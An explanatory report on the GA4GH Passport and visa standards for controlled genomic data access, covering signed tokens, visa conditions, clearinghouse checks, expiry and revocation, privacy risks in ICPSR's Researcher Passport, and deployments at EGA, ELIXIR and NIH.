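Suppose the geneticist works at Stanford University's medical school, and a data access committee has approved her to use a dataset from EGA. She wants to analyse a copy in a secure cloud that another organisation runs. That organisation took no part in the committee's review, so its software needs a reliable way to check the committee's decision.

The GA4GH Passport standard, currently at version 1.2.1, provides a format for portable researcher credentials. A companion standard, GA4GH's *AAI OpenID Connect Profile*, covers how services log researchers in and exchange the results.

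### From the committee's decision to the data

Voisin and colleagues describe five components that carry a permission from a committee to the data. In the geneticist's case they would work like this:

1. The **assertion source** makes the decision. Here it is the committee, which relies on evidence from the geneticist and her university. For a statement about her job, the source would be the university itself.
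2. The **assertion repository** stores the decision. EGA keeps a database in which committees record whom they have approved. It has to trust that whoever enters a permission is acting for the right committee.
3. The **visa issuer** turns the record into a GA4GH visa and signs it, so that others can tell where it came from. EGA does this too. The issuer has to trust that the record is correct.
4. The **passport broker** logs the geneticist in, collects her GA4GH visas from one or more issuers, and delivers them together as a GA4GH Passport. It has to trust the university login that confirms who she is. It passes on other issuers' visas "as is", without vouching for them.
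5. The **passport clearinghouse**, here the cloud's software, compares the visas with the rules for the dataset and allows or refuses access. It has to trust the source, the issuer and the broker, either directly or because a service it trusts has vetted them.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. EGA runs the repository and the issuer for more than a thousand committees, so those committees need no signing software of their own. The clearinghouse's role is the hardest because it must decide which of the others to trust, and GA4GH's standards do not specify how.

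NIH runs its own broker, the Researcher Auth Service, for dbGaP and other collections. NIH's *Researcher Auth Service (RAS) Project Service Offerings* explains that the service confirms who a researcher is but does not approve access to data. NIH also forbids anyone to put its visas into another broker's GA4GH Passport. GA4GH's rules would allow this, because a visa keeps its issuer's signature whichever broker delivers it. A researcher with permissions from both NIH and EGA may therefore need two GA4GH Passports.

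Version 1.2 of the standard changed how a GA4GH Passport can reach the clearinghouse. In the first version, the broker gave the geneticist's analysis software an access token, which is a temporary electronic key. The software sent this token to the clearinghouse, which used it to request her visas from the broker. But the token could also unlock things unrelated to her visas, so it was risky to pass around. The software can now exchange the token with the broker for a signed GA4GH Passport that contains only the visas, and send that to the clearinghouse instead. Brokers must still support the older method, while the exchange is optional. With either method, the geneticist must have agreed to release the information.

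### How a signed web token works

A GA4GH visa is a JSON Web Token, and so is the newer kind of GA4GH Passport. Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, define this general format for passing statements between computers. A signed token is a single line of text in three parts, with dots between them:

- The header names the signing method and usually the key.
- The payload contains the statements, each with a name and a value.
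- The signature lets a recipient check the other two parts.

In an example from Jones and colleagues, the payload contains an issuer, "joe", and an expiry time. Its encoded form begins "eyJpc3MiOiJqb2Ui", which anyone can turn back into readable text with a standard tool. The signature protects a token against changes but does not hide its contents, so GA4GH is right to tell issuers to leave out personal details that nobody needs for an access decision.

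To sign a visa, EGA would use a pair of linked keys, keeping the private key secret and publishing the public one. Its software calculates the signature from the header, the payload and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the header and payload. If somebody changes even one digit of a dataset's number, the check fails, and they cannot calculate a valid new signature without the private key.

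The broker signs the GA4GH Passport as a whole, and each visa inside it has its own signature. GA4GH's *AAI FAQ* explains that both are necessary because, if only the broker signed, a clearinghouse would have to trust it to copy every visa accurately. A faulty or dishonest broker could then change a permission without anyone noticing. Separate signatures let the clearinghouse check each visa against the issuer's key, but they do not stop a broker from leaving a visa out.

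### The contents of a GA4GH visa

The GA4GH specification includes an example Passport for a member of Stanford's medical faculty. One of its visas gives permission to use EGA dataset 432. The table shows what that visa contains, with an illustrative issuer and subject because the published example omits them.

| Field | What it records | Visa for dataset 432 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The service that signed the visa | EGA's signing service |
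| Subject (`sub`) | The account it applies to | The geneticist's account number |
| Type (`type`) | The kind of statement | ControlledAccessGrants |
| Value (`value`) | What the statement is about | The identifier of dataset 432 |
| Source (`source`) | The organisation behind the statement | The dataset's committee at EGA |
| Authority (`by`) | The kind of authority behind it | `dac`, a data access committee |
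| Asserted time (`asserted`) | When the source made the statement | 8 February 2019 |
| Issue time (`iat`) | When the issuer created this visa | 26 January 2020 |
| Expiry (`exp`) | When the visa stops being valid | 8 February 2020 |
| Conditions (`conditions`) | Other visas the person must have | A faculty post at Stanford's medical school |

The asserted and issue times differ because the committee decides once, while the issuer can produce a new visa whenever the geneticist needs one. In this example, the committee decided almost a year before the issuer created the visa. A test visa that Voisin and colleagues obtained from a Finnish application system has a gap of one day.

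The issuer and the source may also differ. GA4GH's *Researcher Identities*, a guide for organisations adopting the standard, gives the example of a permission from a committee at the US National Cancer Institute, where the institute is the source but dbGaP issues the visa. A clearinghouse needs to know both, since it might trust dbGaP to sign for that committee but not for an unrelated one.

Values and sources are usually web addresses that serve as names. The clearinghouse compares them character by character, including capital letters, and must not open them while it makes a decision, so a change to a web page cannot alter anyone's access. However, two versions of an address count as different names even if both lead to the same page, so an organisation has to use one version consistently.

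The `by` field has five possible values. Four match the usual sources of researcher status: `self` for the researcher, `peer` for a colleague with the same status, `system` for an organisation's stored records, and `so` for a signing official. The fifth, `dac`, stands for a data access committee or a body with the same authority.

A visa may omit this field. A clearinghouse must then treat the authority as unknown and reject the visa if its policy requires a particular kind of authority.

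A visa names the organisation behind a statement but usually not the individual who made it. If the committee's approval later turns out to be a mistake, an investigator would have to check the repository's own records to find out who entered it.

### The five standard types

The Stanford example contains at least one visa of each standard type.

| Type | What it states | In the Stanford example | Authority |
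|---|---|---|---|
| AffiliationAndRole | The person's role at an institution | faculty@med.stanford.edu | Signing official |
| ResearcherStatus | The person meets a published definition of a researcher | Bona fide researcher under the registered access model | Signing official |
| AcceptedTermsAndPolicies | The person or organisation has accepted certain terms, or meets certain criteria | The registered access terms | The researcher |
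| ControlledAccessGrants | The person may use a particular dataset | One visa for dataset 710 and one for dataset 432 | Data access committees |
| LinkedIdentities | Two or more accounts belong to the same person | Accounts at two different services | The broker's system |

AffiliationAndRole normally uses the standard university labels "faculty", "student" and "member". An organisation can also agree a more precise label with GA4GH, such as "ega.researcher" for someone EGA recognises as a researcher. A more precise label could avoid the confusion over what "faculty" means, but only if the issuers and clearinghouses involved adopt it.

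AcceptedTermsAndPolicies can cover more than terms of use. GA4GH's guide shows three such visas for one person, covering training, a test and ethics requirements. The authority for all three is `self`, so a clearinghouse would have only the researcher's word that she had passed the test. If the test matters, the policy should require a different authority, such as the test provider's records.

Organisations can also create their own visa types, which a clearinghouse must ignore unless it supports them. In the minutes of GA4GH's *Passports/AAI Technical working Subgroup* (2021), Kurt Rodarmer of NIH explains that the agency did this for dbGaP, putting all of a researcher's permissions into one custom visa. Separate visas would each have needed a signature, which NIH considered too much overhead, and naming each dataset by a web address did not suit dbGaP.

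That choice has two drawbacks. A clearinghouse that supports only the standard types cannot use the NIH visa. And because only NIH can split the visa without breaking its signature, a program that needs one dataset receives the researcher's whole list of permissions. With separate visas, a broker could send only the relevant one.

Rodarmer wanted to replace the full list with smaller, task-specific tokens. However, according to GA4GH's *Passports that scale* (2025), some tokens are still too large to fit in the header of an ordinary web request, which limits adoption of the standard. GA4GH's *Towards Passport / AAI 2.0* (2026) lists task-specific tokens among the priorities for the next major version, along with possible visas for AI agents.

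### Conditions on a permission

The committee for dataset 432 wants its permission to hold only while the geneticist is on the faculty of Stanford's medical school. Its visa therefore has the condition that she also have an AffiliationAndRole visa with the value "faculty@med.stanford.edu" and the medical school as its source. The authority for the affiliation visa can be either a signing official or the school's computer system.

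In the example, a signing official has confirmed her post, so she meets the condition. If she left and her affiliation visa expired, a clearinghouse would have to reject the visa for dataset 432, even if that visa was still in date and had a valid signature.

The match must be exact. A visa would fail if it gave her role as "faculty@stanford.edu", without "med", or if she had stated the affiliation herself. Exact matching prevents guesswork about what counts as equivalent, but a small change in how Stanford describes its staff could deny access to someone who is entitled to the data.

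The visa for dataset 710 has no conditions. In GA4GH's example, the system that manages this permission checks the geneticist's affiliation separately and withdraws the permission if she no longer qualifies. The clearinghouse needs no affiliation visa, which helps researchers whose universities do not share that information. But the clearinghouse cannot tell whether anyone has checked her affiliation recently, and a visa issued before the permission is withdrawn may still work afterwards. For sensitive data, the condition on dataset 432 is better where the university can support it, because the clearinghouse can confirm her affiliation when she requests the data.

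More complicated conditions consist of alternative groups of requirements. The geneticist must meet every requirement in at least one group. If A, B and C are requirements, a condition might be

(A and B) or C.

Another example in the specification has this form:

- **A:** a signing official has confirmed that the person is on the faculty at Heidelberg University.
- **B:** the person has researcher status under the registered access model.
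- **C:** ELIXIR's system has recorded that the person is on the faculty of any institution.

A Heidelberg professor with the official's confirmation and researcher status qualifies through A and B. Without researcher status, she would need C. A Cambridge professor qualifies through C alone if ELIXIR has recorded her position.

In the token, C is the pattern "faculty@*", where the asterisk stands for any text, so it accepts every institution for which ELIXIR issues such a statement. A committee that wanted to admit people only from a few well-known universities would have to list them.

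A single visa must match all the details within one requirement. For example, someone cannot satisfy requirement A by combining a visa from Heidelberg that lacks the official's authority with a visa from an official elsewhere. To prevent endless loops, a visa that has conditions cannot satisfy another visa's condition.

Conditions can require a visa but cannot forbid one, so a committee could not use them to exclude, for example, anyone who also works for an insurance company. Even if the format allowed such a rule, a researcher could easily evade it by leaving out the visa about the insurer, because GA4GH's guide has the broker ask her which visas to release.

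Some clearinghouses do not support conditions because they never expect to receive any. They must still check for the conditions field and reject any visa that has conditions in it. Otherwise, they would ignore the condition on the geneticist's visa and give her access to dataset 432 whether or not she still worked at Stanford.

### Registered access and linked accounts

For registered access, the geneticist needs both a ResearcherStatus visa and an AcceptedTermsAndPolicies visa. Both must have the same value, which is the web address of the paper in which Dyke and colleagues set out the model. If GA4GH later introduced a second version with its own address, and she had researcher status under the old version but had accepted the new terms, the values would not match and a clearinghouse would have to refuse her.

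In the Stanford example, the two visas belong to different accounts. The researcher accepted the terms through account "10001" at one service, while her researcher status belongs to account "abcd" at another. Without further evidence, the accounts could belong to two people, a researcher and someone else who accepted the terms.

The LinkedIdentities visa supplies that evidence. The researcher logs in to both accounts through a broker, which then signs a statement that the accounts belong to the same person. The visa's value lists each account number with the service that issued it, since two services might use the same number for different people. A clearinghouse that trusts this broker can then count the two visas together.

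Links can also form a chain. If one trusted visa links account A to account B and another links B to C, a clearinghouse may treat all three accounts as belonging to the same person. The clearinghouse needs to trust every link it uses, so one careless broker can make the whole chain unreliable.

GA4GH's guide has a similar example in which the evidence comes from two universities. A colleague at Cambridge confirms that someone is a bona fide researcher, and ELIXIR issues a visa recording this. The researcher accepts the terms through her Heidelberg account, and Heidelberg issues a second visa for this. To let her in, a clearinghouse must already have decided to trust ELIXIR and Heidelberg as issuers, Cambridge and Heidelberg as sources, and whoever linked her accounts.

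A link shows that somebody could log in to both accounts. That is good evidence that the accounts belong to one person, but two colleagues who shared their passwords could create the same link. The link may also join an account whose owner has shown government identity documents to one that anybody could open with an email address. NIH does not let partner organisations link outside accounts to those in its own service, because this would weaken its control over how people prove their identity and log in. The rule is less convenient for researchers but reasonable for data that require verified identity.

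### How a clearinghouse decides

GA4GH's guide gives an order for the clearinghouse's checks, written for the first version of the standard. Adapted to the current version and to a request for dataset 432, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Check that the GA4GH Passport comes from a broker on the clearinghouse's list of trusted brokers.
2. Check the broker's signature with a key from a trusted location. Confirm that the GA4GH Passport has not expired and, if it names intended recipients, that the clearinghouse is one of them.
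3. Ignore any visas that have no bearing on the request, including custom types that the clearinghouse does not support.
4. For each remaining visa, check that the issuer is on the trusted list, that the signature fits the issuer's key, and that the visa has not expired.
5. Look for a ControlledAccessGrants visa whose value is dataset 432, whose source is the right committee at EGA, and whose authority is `dac`.
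6. Read that visa's conditions. Look for an affiliation visa that meets them, from a source that the clearinghouse trusts.
7. If the two visas belong to different accounts, look for a LinkedIdentities visa from a trusted broker that joins them.
8. Allow access if every necessary check has succeeded. Otherwise, refuse it.

The geneticist passes the check if the clearinghouse trusts the organisations involved and both visas belong to the same account. The clearinghouse may then give her temporary permission to read the files in the cloud, or fetch the data for her.

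Three bad GA4GH Passports show why the checks are separate. In the first, a dishonest broker changes "432" to "433" inside the dataset visa and then signs the Passport with its own key. The broker is on the trusted list and its signature is valid, so steps 1 and 2 pass. The Passport fails at step 4 because EGA's signature no longer matches the altered visa.

The second contains a forgery. An attacker writes a visa for dataset 432, names EGA as the issuer and signs it with his own private key. A visa's header can include the web address of the public key, and he enters an address he controls. Suppose a careless broker accepts the visa and puts it in a GA4GH Passport. If the clearinghouse fetched the key from that address, the signature would pass verification. GA4GH therefore requires a clearinghouse to confirm that an address belongs to the named issuer before using it. The forgery fails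 this check at step 4, and the clearinghouse never contacts the attacker's server. Some organisations, including NIH according to GA4GH, avoid the danger by exchanging public keys in advance, which works well with a small number of partners.

In the third, every visa is genuine. A researcher who has left Stanford still has an unexpired visa for dataset 432, and a friend on the medical faculty has a current affiliation visa. They persuade a broker to combine the two visas. Both signatures are valid and the affiliation meets the committee's requirement, so the first six steps succeed. Step 7 fails because the visas belong to different accounts and no trusted broker has linked them. If the broker that combined the visas also signed a false link, the outcome would depend on whether the clearinghouse trusted that broker to link accounts.

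### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature is strong evidence that a visa came from its issuer and has not been altered, but only while the issuer keeps its private key secret. Anyone who stole the key could sign visas that pass every check.

By signing, an issuer promises that it has represented the source's statement faithfully. The clearinghouse has to trust that promise, because the signature does not prove that the committee made the decision. If a committee member accidentally enters the wrong account number at EGA, EGA will sign a valid permission for the wrong person.

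The signature also does not prove that the person presenting a GA4GH Passport is the person it describes. In the GA4GH minutes, Rodarmer objected to "bearer" tokens, which work for whoever has them. He wanted tokens that only a particular user or computer could use. The current standard reduces the risk in other ways. Services must encrypt their connections, and a broker can name the recipients for which a GA4GH Passport is valid. Software must prove its identity before it exchanges an access token for a GA4GH Passport. NIH goes further and requires the computers at both ends to identify themselves with approved certificates before they exchange a GA4GH Passport.

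The signature also does not show whether the committee's judgement was sound. A careful committee and a careless one can issue visas that differ only in their names and dates. GA4GH confirms that a Passport conveys a permission but not the details of the approval process, such as how the committee verified the applicant's identity or whether it compared her proposed use with the data's terms.

This limits what the cloud's software can enforce. The committee may have approved dataset 432 for a study of depression, but the visa does not include that purpose, so the clearinghouse cannot check whether the geneticist is using the data to study something else. Another committee that saw the visa would have to ask its counterpart at EGA what it had approved and on what evidence.

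## Ending access and correcting mistaken credentials

A credential records what was true when somebody made a statement about a researcher, and it can keep working after the facts change. An archive that vets only its own users can close an account as soon as it learns of a problem. With a portable credential, several organizations may have to act. If the geneticist leaves Stanford, the university knows first, the data access committee decides whether to end her permission, and a cloud provider that took no part in either step has to enforce the decision.

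The most predictable reason to end a researcher's access is a change of employer. Voisin and colleagues explain that her university and the organisation behind the committee have typically signed an agreement that ends her access when she leaves. She might also break the agreement, for example by giving data to a colleague whom the committee has not approved. Or someone might steal her password and use her credential, even though every statement in it would still be true of her.

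### The GA4GH expiry rule

Every GA4GH visa has an expiry time, which limits the damage even if nobody reports a change. When a user asks for access for a set period, the clearinghouse has to make sure that the visa will last that long. GA4GH gives this rule:

now + requested duration < min(expiry time, asserted time + local maximum)

The asserted time is when the committee made its decision, and "min" means the earlier of the two times in brackets. The optional local maximum lets a clearinghouse refuse to rely on old decisions, whatever expiry time the issuer chose.

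GA4GH's Stanford example includes a visa for dataset 710, with times given in seconds since the start of 1970. The committee approved access at 1549632872, in February 2019, and the visa expires exactly 365 days later, at 1581168872. Suppose the geneticist asks for access at 1580000100, in late January 2020.

| Request | Local maximum | Access would end at | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
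| 7 days | None | 1580604900 | 1581168872 | Pass |
| 14 days | None | 1581209700 | 1581168872 | Fail |
| 7 days | 355 days | 1580604900 | 1580304872 | Fail |

The 14-day request would run about 11 hours past the deadline. She could get roughly 13 and a half days, or three and a half if the local maximum applies. She cannot extend that maximum by asking the issuer for a new visa, because it is counted from the committee's decision.

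GA4GH also allows a simpler rule for systems that use very short-lived tokens or have a good way to revoke access. The current time plus the access token's lifetime, such as an hour, must be earlier than the visa's expiry time.

If access depends on several visas, the earliest deadline applies. Dataset 432 requires a post at Stanford's medical school, but the permission expires about 11 hours before the affiliation visa, so the permission sets the limit. The issuer created the affiliation visa in January 2020, 351 days after the signing official had confirmed the researcher's post. If she had left in the meantime and nobody had told the issuer, she would still have met the committee's condition. The committee cannot require a more recent confirmation, because GA4GH does not let conditions refer to times, but the clearinghouse could do so by setting a short local maximum for affiliation visas.

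GA4GH treats a credential's expiry as the point after which the provider grants no new access and begins to remove the user's existing access, possibly after a short delay. If the user has downloaded the data, the provider cannot revoke access to that copy and must rely on the user's promise to delete it.

### How long access lingers

Access can end sooner if each visa lasts only a short time. Linden, Kuba and colleagues (2021) show a real visa from EGA that lasts one hour, although the committee had approved access almost two months earlier. If the committee withdraws its approval, EGA can stop issuing new visas. Decoding the sample GA4GH Passport in NIH's documentation shows that it lasts 12 hours.

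Another way is polling, in which software repeatedly checks with the service that issued a token whether it is still valid. GA4GH allows each clearinghouse to do this at most once an hour. One type of visa depends on polling, because a clearinghouse must reject such a visa once it is more than an hour old unless a poll confirms it. But GA4GH proposes to remove this type and tells new issuers to use another, which they may issue without a way to revoke it. Short lifetimes will therefore matter more as the standard develops.

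*Recommendations for Token Lifetimes* (Hardt, Ardizzione and colleagues, 2025) explains why revocation is difficult. It covers the access tokens that research services use, but its reasoning also applies to visas. Software that checks only a token's signature never contacts the issuer, so it cannot detect that the token has been revoked. The paper recommends that such tokens last one hour, and at most six, about as long as a typical response to a security incident takes. Tokens that software must check with the issuer can last up to 25 hours.

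*Token life time and revocation guidance* (Hardt and Liampotis, 2024) lists extra network traffic and more work for the issuer as drawbacks of those checks. Very short-lived visas put a similar load on the issuer, which must keep replacing them, and an outage at the issuer could lock out everyone whose visa expires before service is restored.

The third method is to require a current affiliation, as the committee for dataset 432 does. How quickly this ends access depends on the university. REFEDS (2023), which sets common rules for university login systems, gives universities a standard way to state whether their affiliation labels reflect a departure within 31 days or within one day. Both periods start when the university decides that the person no longer holds the role, so slow paperwork before that decision adds to the delay.

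| Method | How long new access stays possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One-year visa, no other check | Up to a year | Very little |
| One-hour visa | About an hour after the issuer's record changes | Constant renewal, and dependence on the issuer being online |
| Hourly polling | About an hour after the issuer's record changes | Network traffic, and a token that software can check online |
| Condition on affiliation | Until the affiliation visa expires, plus any delay at the university | A university that supplies current information |

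The first three methods can deal with a broken agreement if someone discovers the breach and tells the committee, but a condition on affiliation works only if the university dismisses the researcher.

The slowest step usually determines how long access continues after it should have ended. Suppose a university takes 31 days to change the geneticist's label, and she logs in to ELIXIR just before it does. ELIXIR keeps researcher status for up to 12 months, so she could still count as a researcher about 13 months after leaving. Confirming her status every month would remove most of this delay, while making each visa expire after a minute instead of an hour would make almost no difference.

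None of these methods does much about a stolen password. A thief who can log in as the geneticist can collect a fresh visa every hour, because her affiliation is still genuine. Somebody has to notice the theft and suspend the account. IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft internet standard, would then let a security system tell a login server to revoke a user's tokens with one request. That would be faster than waiting for each service to poll, but it would not reach software that checks only signatures.

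### Analyses that outlast a visa

Short-lived visas are awkward for genomics because an analysis can run for days. Linden, Kuba and colleagues describe two ways to handle one that outlasts its visa. The clearinghouse can request a new visa and stop the analysis if the request fails, or it can check the visa only at the start and let the analysis finish. The second option is more convenient for researchers, but a one-hour visa can then give several days of access.

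Terra, a cloud platform for biomedical research, requires researchers who want to use NIH's controlled data to link their Terra and NIH accounts, and the link expires after 15 days. Baumann, in *Access controlled data files by linking with RAS in Terra*, warns that a multi-day analysis will fail if the link expires while it is running. Users can renew the link at any time, which restarts the 15 days, so it makes sense to renew just before starting a long job. A researcher who forgets may lose days of work even though nobody has questioned her right to the data.

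A fairer rule would treat an expired visa differently from a withdrawn permission. If the issuer is offline, the provider could let the analysis continue for a few hours while it keeps trying to get a new visa. If the issuer replies that the committee has withdrawn its approval, the provider should stop the analysis at once. This requires the issuer to send a refusal that software can distinguish from a technical fault.

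### Privacy risks in the Researcher Passport

Ending access quickly helps only if the reason for ending it is correct. ICPSR's planned Researcher Passport raised this problem early because the credential would include a researcher's history with restricted data. *Open Badge project boosts push for research credentials you can see* (2018), a University of Michigan announcement from the project, mentioned records of "alleged or proven misconduct".

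Mhaidli and colleagues assessed the privacy risks while the system was still a prototype. They interviewed 15 people in three groups:

- three people who were managing the project or its software;
- two privacy researchers and two officers who handled freedom of information requests, since the public might be able to request some of the records;
- three potential users, one person who decided on access to data, one university representative, and three ICPSR staff who dealt with broken data agreements.

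They also tried out ICPSR's existing system and traced where each piece of information went. They then wrote scenarios of what could go wrong, twelve according to the text but thirteen in the table. The extra one is that ICPSR might use the information to gain an advantage over other repositories.

The team judged most of the scenarios unlikely but potentially severe. These ratings are informed guesses, since nobody was using the prototype to get data yet and there were no incidents to count. Only three of the interviewees were potential users, so the team may also have missed some ways a bad record could hurt a researcher.

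The assessment proposes 17 remedies: three changes to the design, 13 policies and one technical measure (encrypting the database). It recommends adopting five of them directly: a second login step, encryption, a plan for data breaches, clear policies on how ICPSR uses researchers' information, and a way for researchers to choose what they share. These are sensible, but they mostly protect the record from outsiders or explain how ICPSR uses it. According to the assessment's table, none of the five addresses the risk that the record is wrong.

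### A wrong record

A Researcher Passport could be wrong because someone entered a fact incorrectly, a check failed, or the information went out of date. Mhaidli and colleagues consider such errors unlikely but severe, because they could shut out a researcher who should have access or admit one who should not.

If ICPSR's record omits the geneticist's confidentiality training, she will probably notice when an archive refuses her access. Under the assessment's proposals, the archive would tell her why, and she could ask ICPSR to check the training again. If the mistake was in something ICPSR had added itself, such as a record of a broken agreement, a staff member would review it.

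A researcher whose record credits her with training she never took has little reason to report the error, and may not even know about it. Complaints will therefore uncover mainly the errors that hurt researchers, so the issuer has to look for the errors that benefit them. The assessment suggests contacting universities, confirming that publications exist, and interviewing researchers. Staff could also create a fake Researcher Passport with false qualifications to see whether the checks catch it. Mhaidli and colleagues warn that such audits are likely to be expensive and could intrude on researchers' privacy, which is a reason to audit only a sample.

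After correcting the original record, the issuer also has to sign a new GA4GH visa. The old one may keep working until it expires, which hardly matters if it lasts only an hour. But an archive that refused the geneticist last month will not reopen her application just because a new visa exists. The issuer would need to know which archives or AI developers had relied on the mistake, and tell them. Keeping that list creates a privacy risk, because it would show where each researcher had applied.

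### An unfair block

The assessment rates it moderately likely that a researcher will be unfairly blocked because of a past infraction, which makes this one of the likelier scenarios. The concern is that the mere presence of an infraction might sway whoever reviews the next application. Losing a laptop and selling a dataset to a company are both serious breaches, but they differ greatly as evidence of whether a researcher can be trusted.

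Suppose the geneticist lost an encrypted laptop six years ago, reported it the same day, and has had no problems since. If her record says only "data agreement violation, 2020", a cautious reviewer may reject her. Mhaidli and colleagues would let her add a comment next to the entry, though they admit that reviewers might not notice it. A better entry would itself include the cause and what she did about it, so that reviewers would not have to rely on her word alone.

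One proposed feature of the Researcher Passport would have made matters worse. It might have given each researcher a numerical score based on her qualifications and past use of data, with higher scores giving access to more sensitive datasets. As the assessment points out, reviewers might rely on the score and ignore other useful information. The score also wouldn't show whether the geneticist had lost points for losing a laptop or for trying to identify participants. For low-risk data, the system might have made some decisions automatically. The assessment suggests letting researchers opt out or ask for a person to review the result.

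The assessment proposes that when an archive rejects a researcher, a second reviewer consider both sides and make a final decision. That works within one institution, but if another archive recorded the infraction, she may need two appeals. The archive that rejected her can reconsider how much weight to give the infraction, but it probably cannot find out whether it happened. The archive that recorded it can investigate, but it cannot make other archives admit her. A trust framework should specify which body hears each complaint and how quickly it must answer, because otherwise each archive could send her to the other.

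### A borrowed passport

Someone could use another person's Researcher Passport by stealing or borrowing the login details. The assessment describes this as unlikely but severe, because an unvetted person would gain access to sensitive data.

A second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, protects well against a stolen password. It does much less to prevent account lending, since the geneticist could read the code out to a colleague. Checking her identity documents when she opens the account would not help much either. NIH requires both measures for its controlled-access repositories and warns users that they may lose access if they share their login details.

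Mhaidli and colleagues suggest marking the records of people who share a Researcher Passport, or requiring them to pass extra checks. They also note that lending and theft can look the same from outside. If someone in an unfamiliar country uses the geneticist's passport to download a dataset, she may have lent it to a friend or had it stolen. If it was stolen, a mark for misconduct would be unjust and could lead other archives to block her.

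The safest response is for the issuer to suspend the account immediately, because waiting could expose more data. It should record the suspension as a security measure, without suggesting blame, and restore her access once she has proved her identity and secured the account. It should record misconduct only if an investigation finds that she lent out her login.

### How long misconduct should stay on record

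Archives have good reason to want a lasting record. At present, a researcher who deliberately identifies participants at one archive may look like any other first-time applicant at the next. If she could delete the entry at will, the record would be worthless to the archives that most need it. For the same reason, under the assessment's proposal, researchers could hide parts of their Researcher Passport from other people but not from those deciding on access.

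A permanent record can also harm a researcher more than the offence warrants. Mhaidli and colleagues worry that employers might ask to see a job applicant's Researcher Passport, or that a leaked record might put off collaborators. They suggest removing some infractions after about ten years, or sooner if the researcher completes suitable training. The worst offences, such as deliberately leaking data or trying to identify participants, might stay on the record permanently. They doubt that training fully makes up for a breach, and some datasets may be too sensitive for anyone with a past infraction.

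The same tension affects records of ordinary use. The assessment suggests letting researchers delete their history with a dataset after about five years. This could protect someone who has worked on a politically charged subject, such as a survey of transgender people, and fears being targeted for it. But she would lose the evidence that she had handled sensitive data responsibly. Her record could instead drop the names of the datasets and keep a statement that she had used highly sensitive data for five years without a breach.

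Archives should treat allegations differently from findings. An archive that suspects the geneticist of a serious breach should be able to suspend her access to its own data while it investigates. Sending the allegation to every other archive would punish her before she could answer it, but if the archive waits for a finding, a guilty researcher could use the time to obtain data elsewhere. A reasonable compromise would be to share an allegation early only if there is strong evidence of continuing danger, and to withdraw it automatically unless the archive confirms it by a fixed date.

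Once there is a finding, the entry should state who made it, what happened, how serious it was, whether an appeal is pending, and when the entry will lapse. If the researcher wins her appeal, the archive should remove the entry and tell everyone who received it. Marking the entry "overturned" would be accurate, but future reviewers would still learn that somebody had accused her.

It is also hard to decide where to keep such an entry. A visa recording misconduct would be useless in a GA4GH Passport, because the researcher could decline to release it. Archives could instead consult a shared register, but a central list of accused and sanctioned researchers would attract hackers. Or an issuer could provide a short-lived visa confirming that a researcher is in good standing, and stop renewing it after a serious finding. This would reveal less about what she had done, and she could not hide the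 problem by withholding the visa. However, an archive that saw no such visa could not tell whether she had lost a laptop or leaked data deliberately, so it would still have to ask the issuer before making a fair decision.

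## Whether genomics repositories accept each other's decisions

A repository can act on another committee's decision in two ways, which require very different amounts of trust. One is to enforce a decision the committee made about its own data, as a cloud provider does when it lets the geneticist use its copy of dataset 432. The committee gives up no control, since it would have had the final say over that copy anyway.

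The other way is recognition. Suppose GHGA has a different set of genomes from people with depression, under a separate committee. If that committee admits her because the committee for dataset 432 already has, it is relying on the first committee's judgement about her, and perhaps about her project too.

If a researcher needs four datasets, each with its own committee and a copy in each of three clouds, the hosts of all 12 copies need to know that she has permission. Enforcement of the committees' decisions can be automatic for all 12, but four committees still have to review her request. Only recognition, where one committee accepts another's decision, could reduce the number of full reviews. Enforcement and recognition use the same kind of GA4GH visa, so counting visas or committees doesn't show which is happening.

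Voisin and colleagues described three deployments of GA4GH Passports in 2021. The table shows what each one spares researchers, taking later developments into account.

| Deployment | Repeated logins | Copied permissions or data | Second committee review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIXIR and EGA | Fewer | Fewer | Still required |
| NIH's Researcher Auth Service | Fewer | Fewer | Still required |
| Autism Sharing Initiative | Fewer | Fewer, since data stay where they are | Members planned to let each other skip it, but the reported results include no example |

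GA4GH Passports can eliminate repeated proof of identity, but none of the three deployments has shown that they eliminate repeated committee reviews. *Federated, governed, and interoperable?* (Tangaro, Chiara and colleagues, 2026) goes further than this evidence in stating that Passports eliminate redundant applications to multiple archives.

### ELIXIR and EGA

In 2021, 32 ELIXIR services used access information from GA4GH Passports. Most were probably test services, since only six production services requested Passports that August.

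EGA could deliver permissions from 1,349 committees, but those committees did not accept each other's permissions. According to Voisin and colleagues, researchers can access each controlled dataset only with a visa from its own committee.

*DS-PACK*, a paper on software for managing access to human data, explains that EGA offers a template agreement, but each data access committee drafts its own version and signs it with each applicant. A researcher who wants data from five committees must therefore apply five times and may have to sign five different agreements.

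All databases in ELIXIR's Beacon Network accept one confirmation of researcher status, so they don't each repeat the check. But that decision is only about the person, and it gives access only to searches and summaries.

EGA now has more than 9,000 studies and 20,000 terabytes of data, according to Tangaro and colleagues, but support for GA4GH Passports has not always kept up with its growth. In 2021, Voisin and colleagues described how Galaxy, a platform for running analyses, could present a researcher's Passport to download a protected dataset. Three years later, *FAIR data retrieval for sensitive clinical research data in Galaxy* reported that the version of EGA's download tool in Galaxy still lacked this feature.

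The European Genomic Data Infrastructure, a larger network, is now adopting the standard. It links national collections of genomes so that researchers can analyse them without moving them to one place. The network has chosen GA4GH Passports, Life Science Login and an application system called REMS as its shared access controls, according to *The Portuguese Beacon*, a 2026 paper on Portugal's part of the network.

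With these tools, a computer in Portugal could read and enforce a Finnish committee's decision about Finnish data, but a Portuguese committee would still have to decide about Portuguese data. The Portuguese committee might not be legally allowed to defer to the Finnish one. Tangaro and colleagues note that some EU countries require an ethics committee to approve each new use of genomic data, while others accept one broad consent for many future studies.

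### NIH's Researcher Auth Service

According to an NIH presentation published by Internet2 (2023), the agency wanted to stop copying its committees' decisions into several disconnected repositories and to spare researchers from keeping separate accounts and signing in repeatedly. Its Researcher Auth Service gives each researcher one login and one signed set of permissions that many platforms can read.

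In 2021, several platforms had not yet finished connecting to it. BioData Catalyst, an NIH-supported analysis platform, switched to direct login through the service in March 2025. A year later it opened more than 30 petabytes of DNA sequence data to users whose GA4GH Passports show that they have permission, according to its *Release Note* (2026) of 11 March. That is more data than EGA's whole archive holds.

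Terra made the same change in March 2026 for data from AnVIL, a collection run by NIH's genome institute. It had relied on files from dbGaP that listed who had permission, a method that Terra's *RAS Integration for AnVIL Data* (2026) calls "brittle" and "error-prone".

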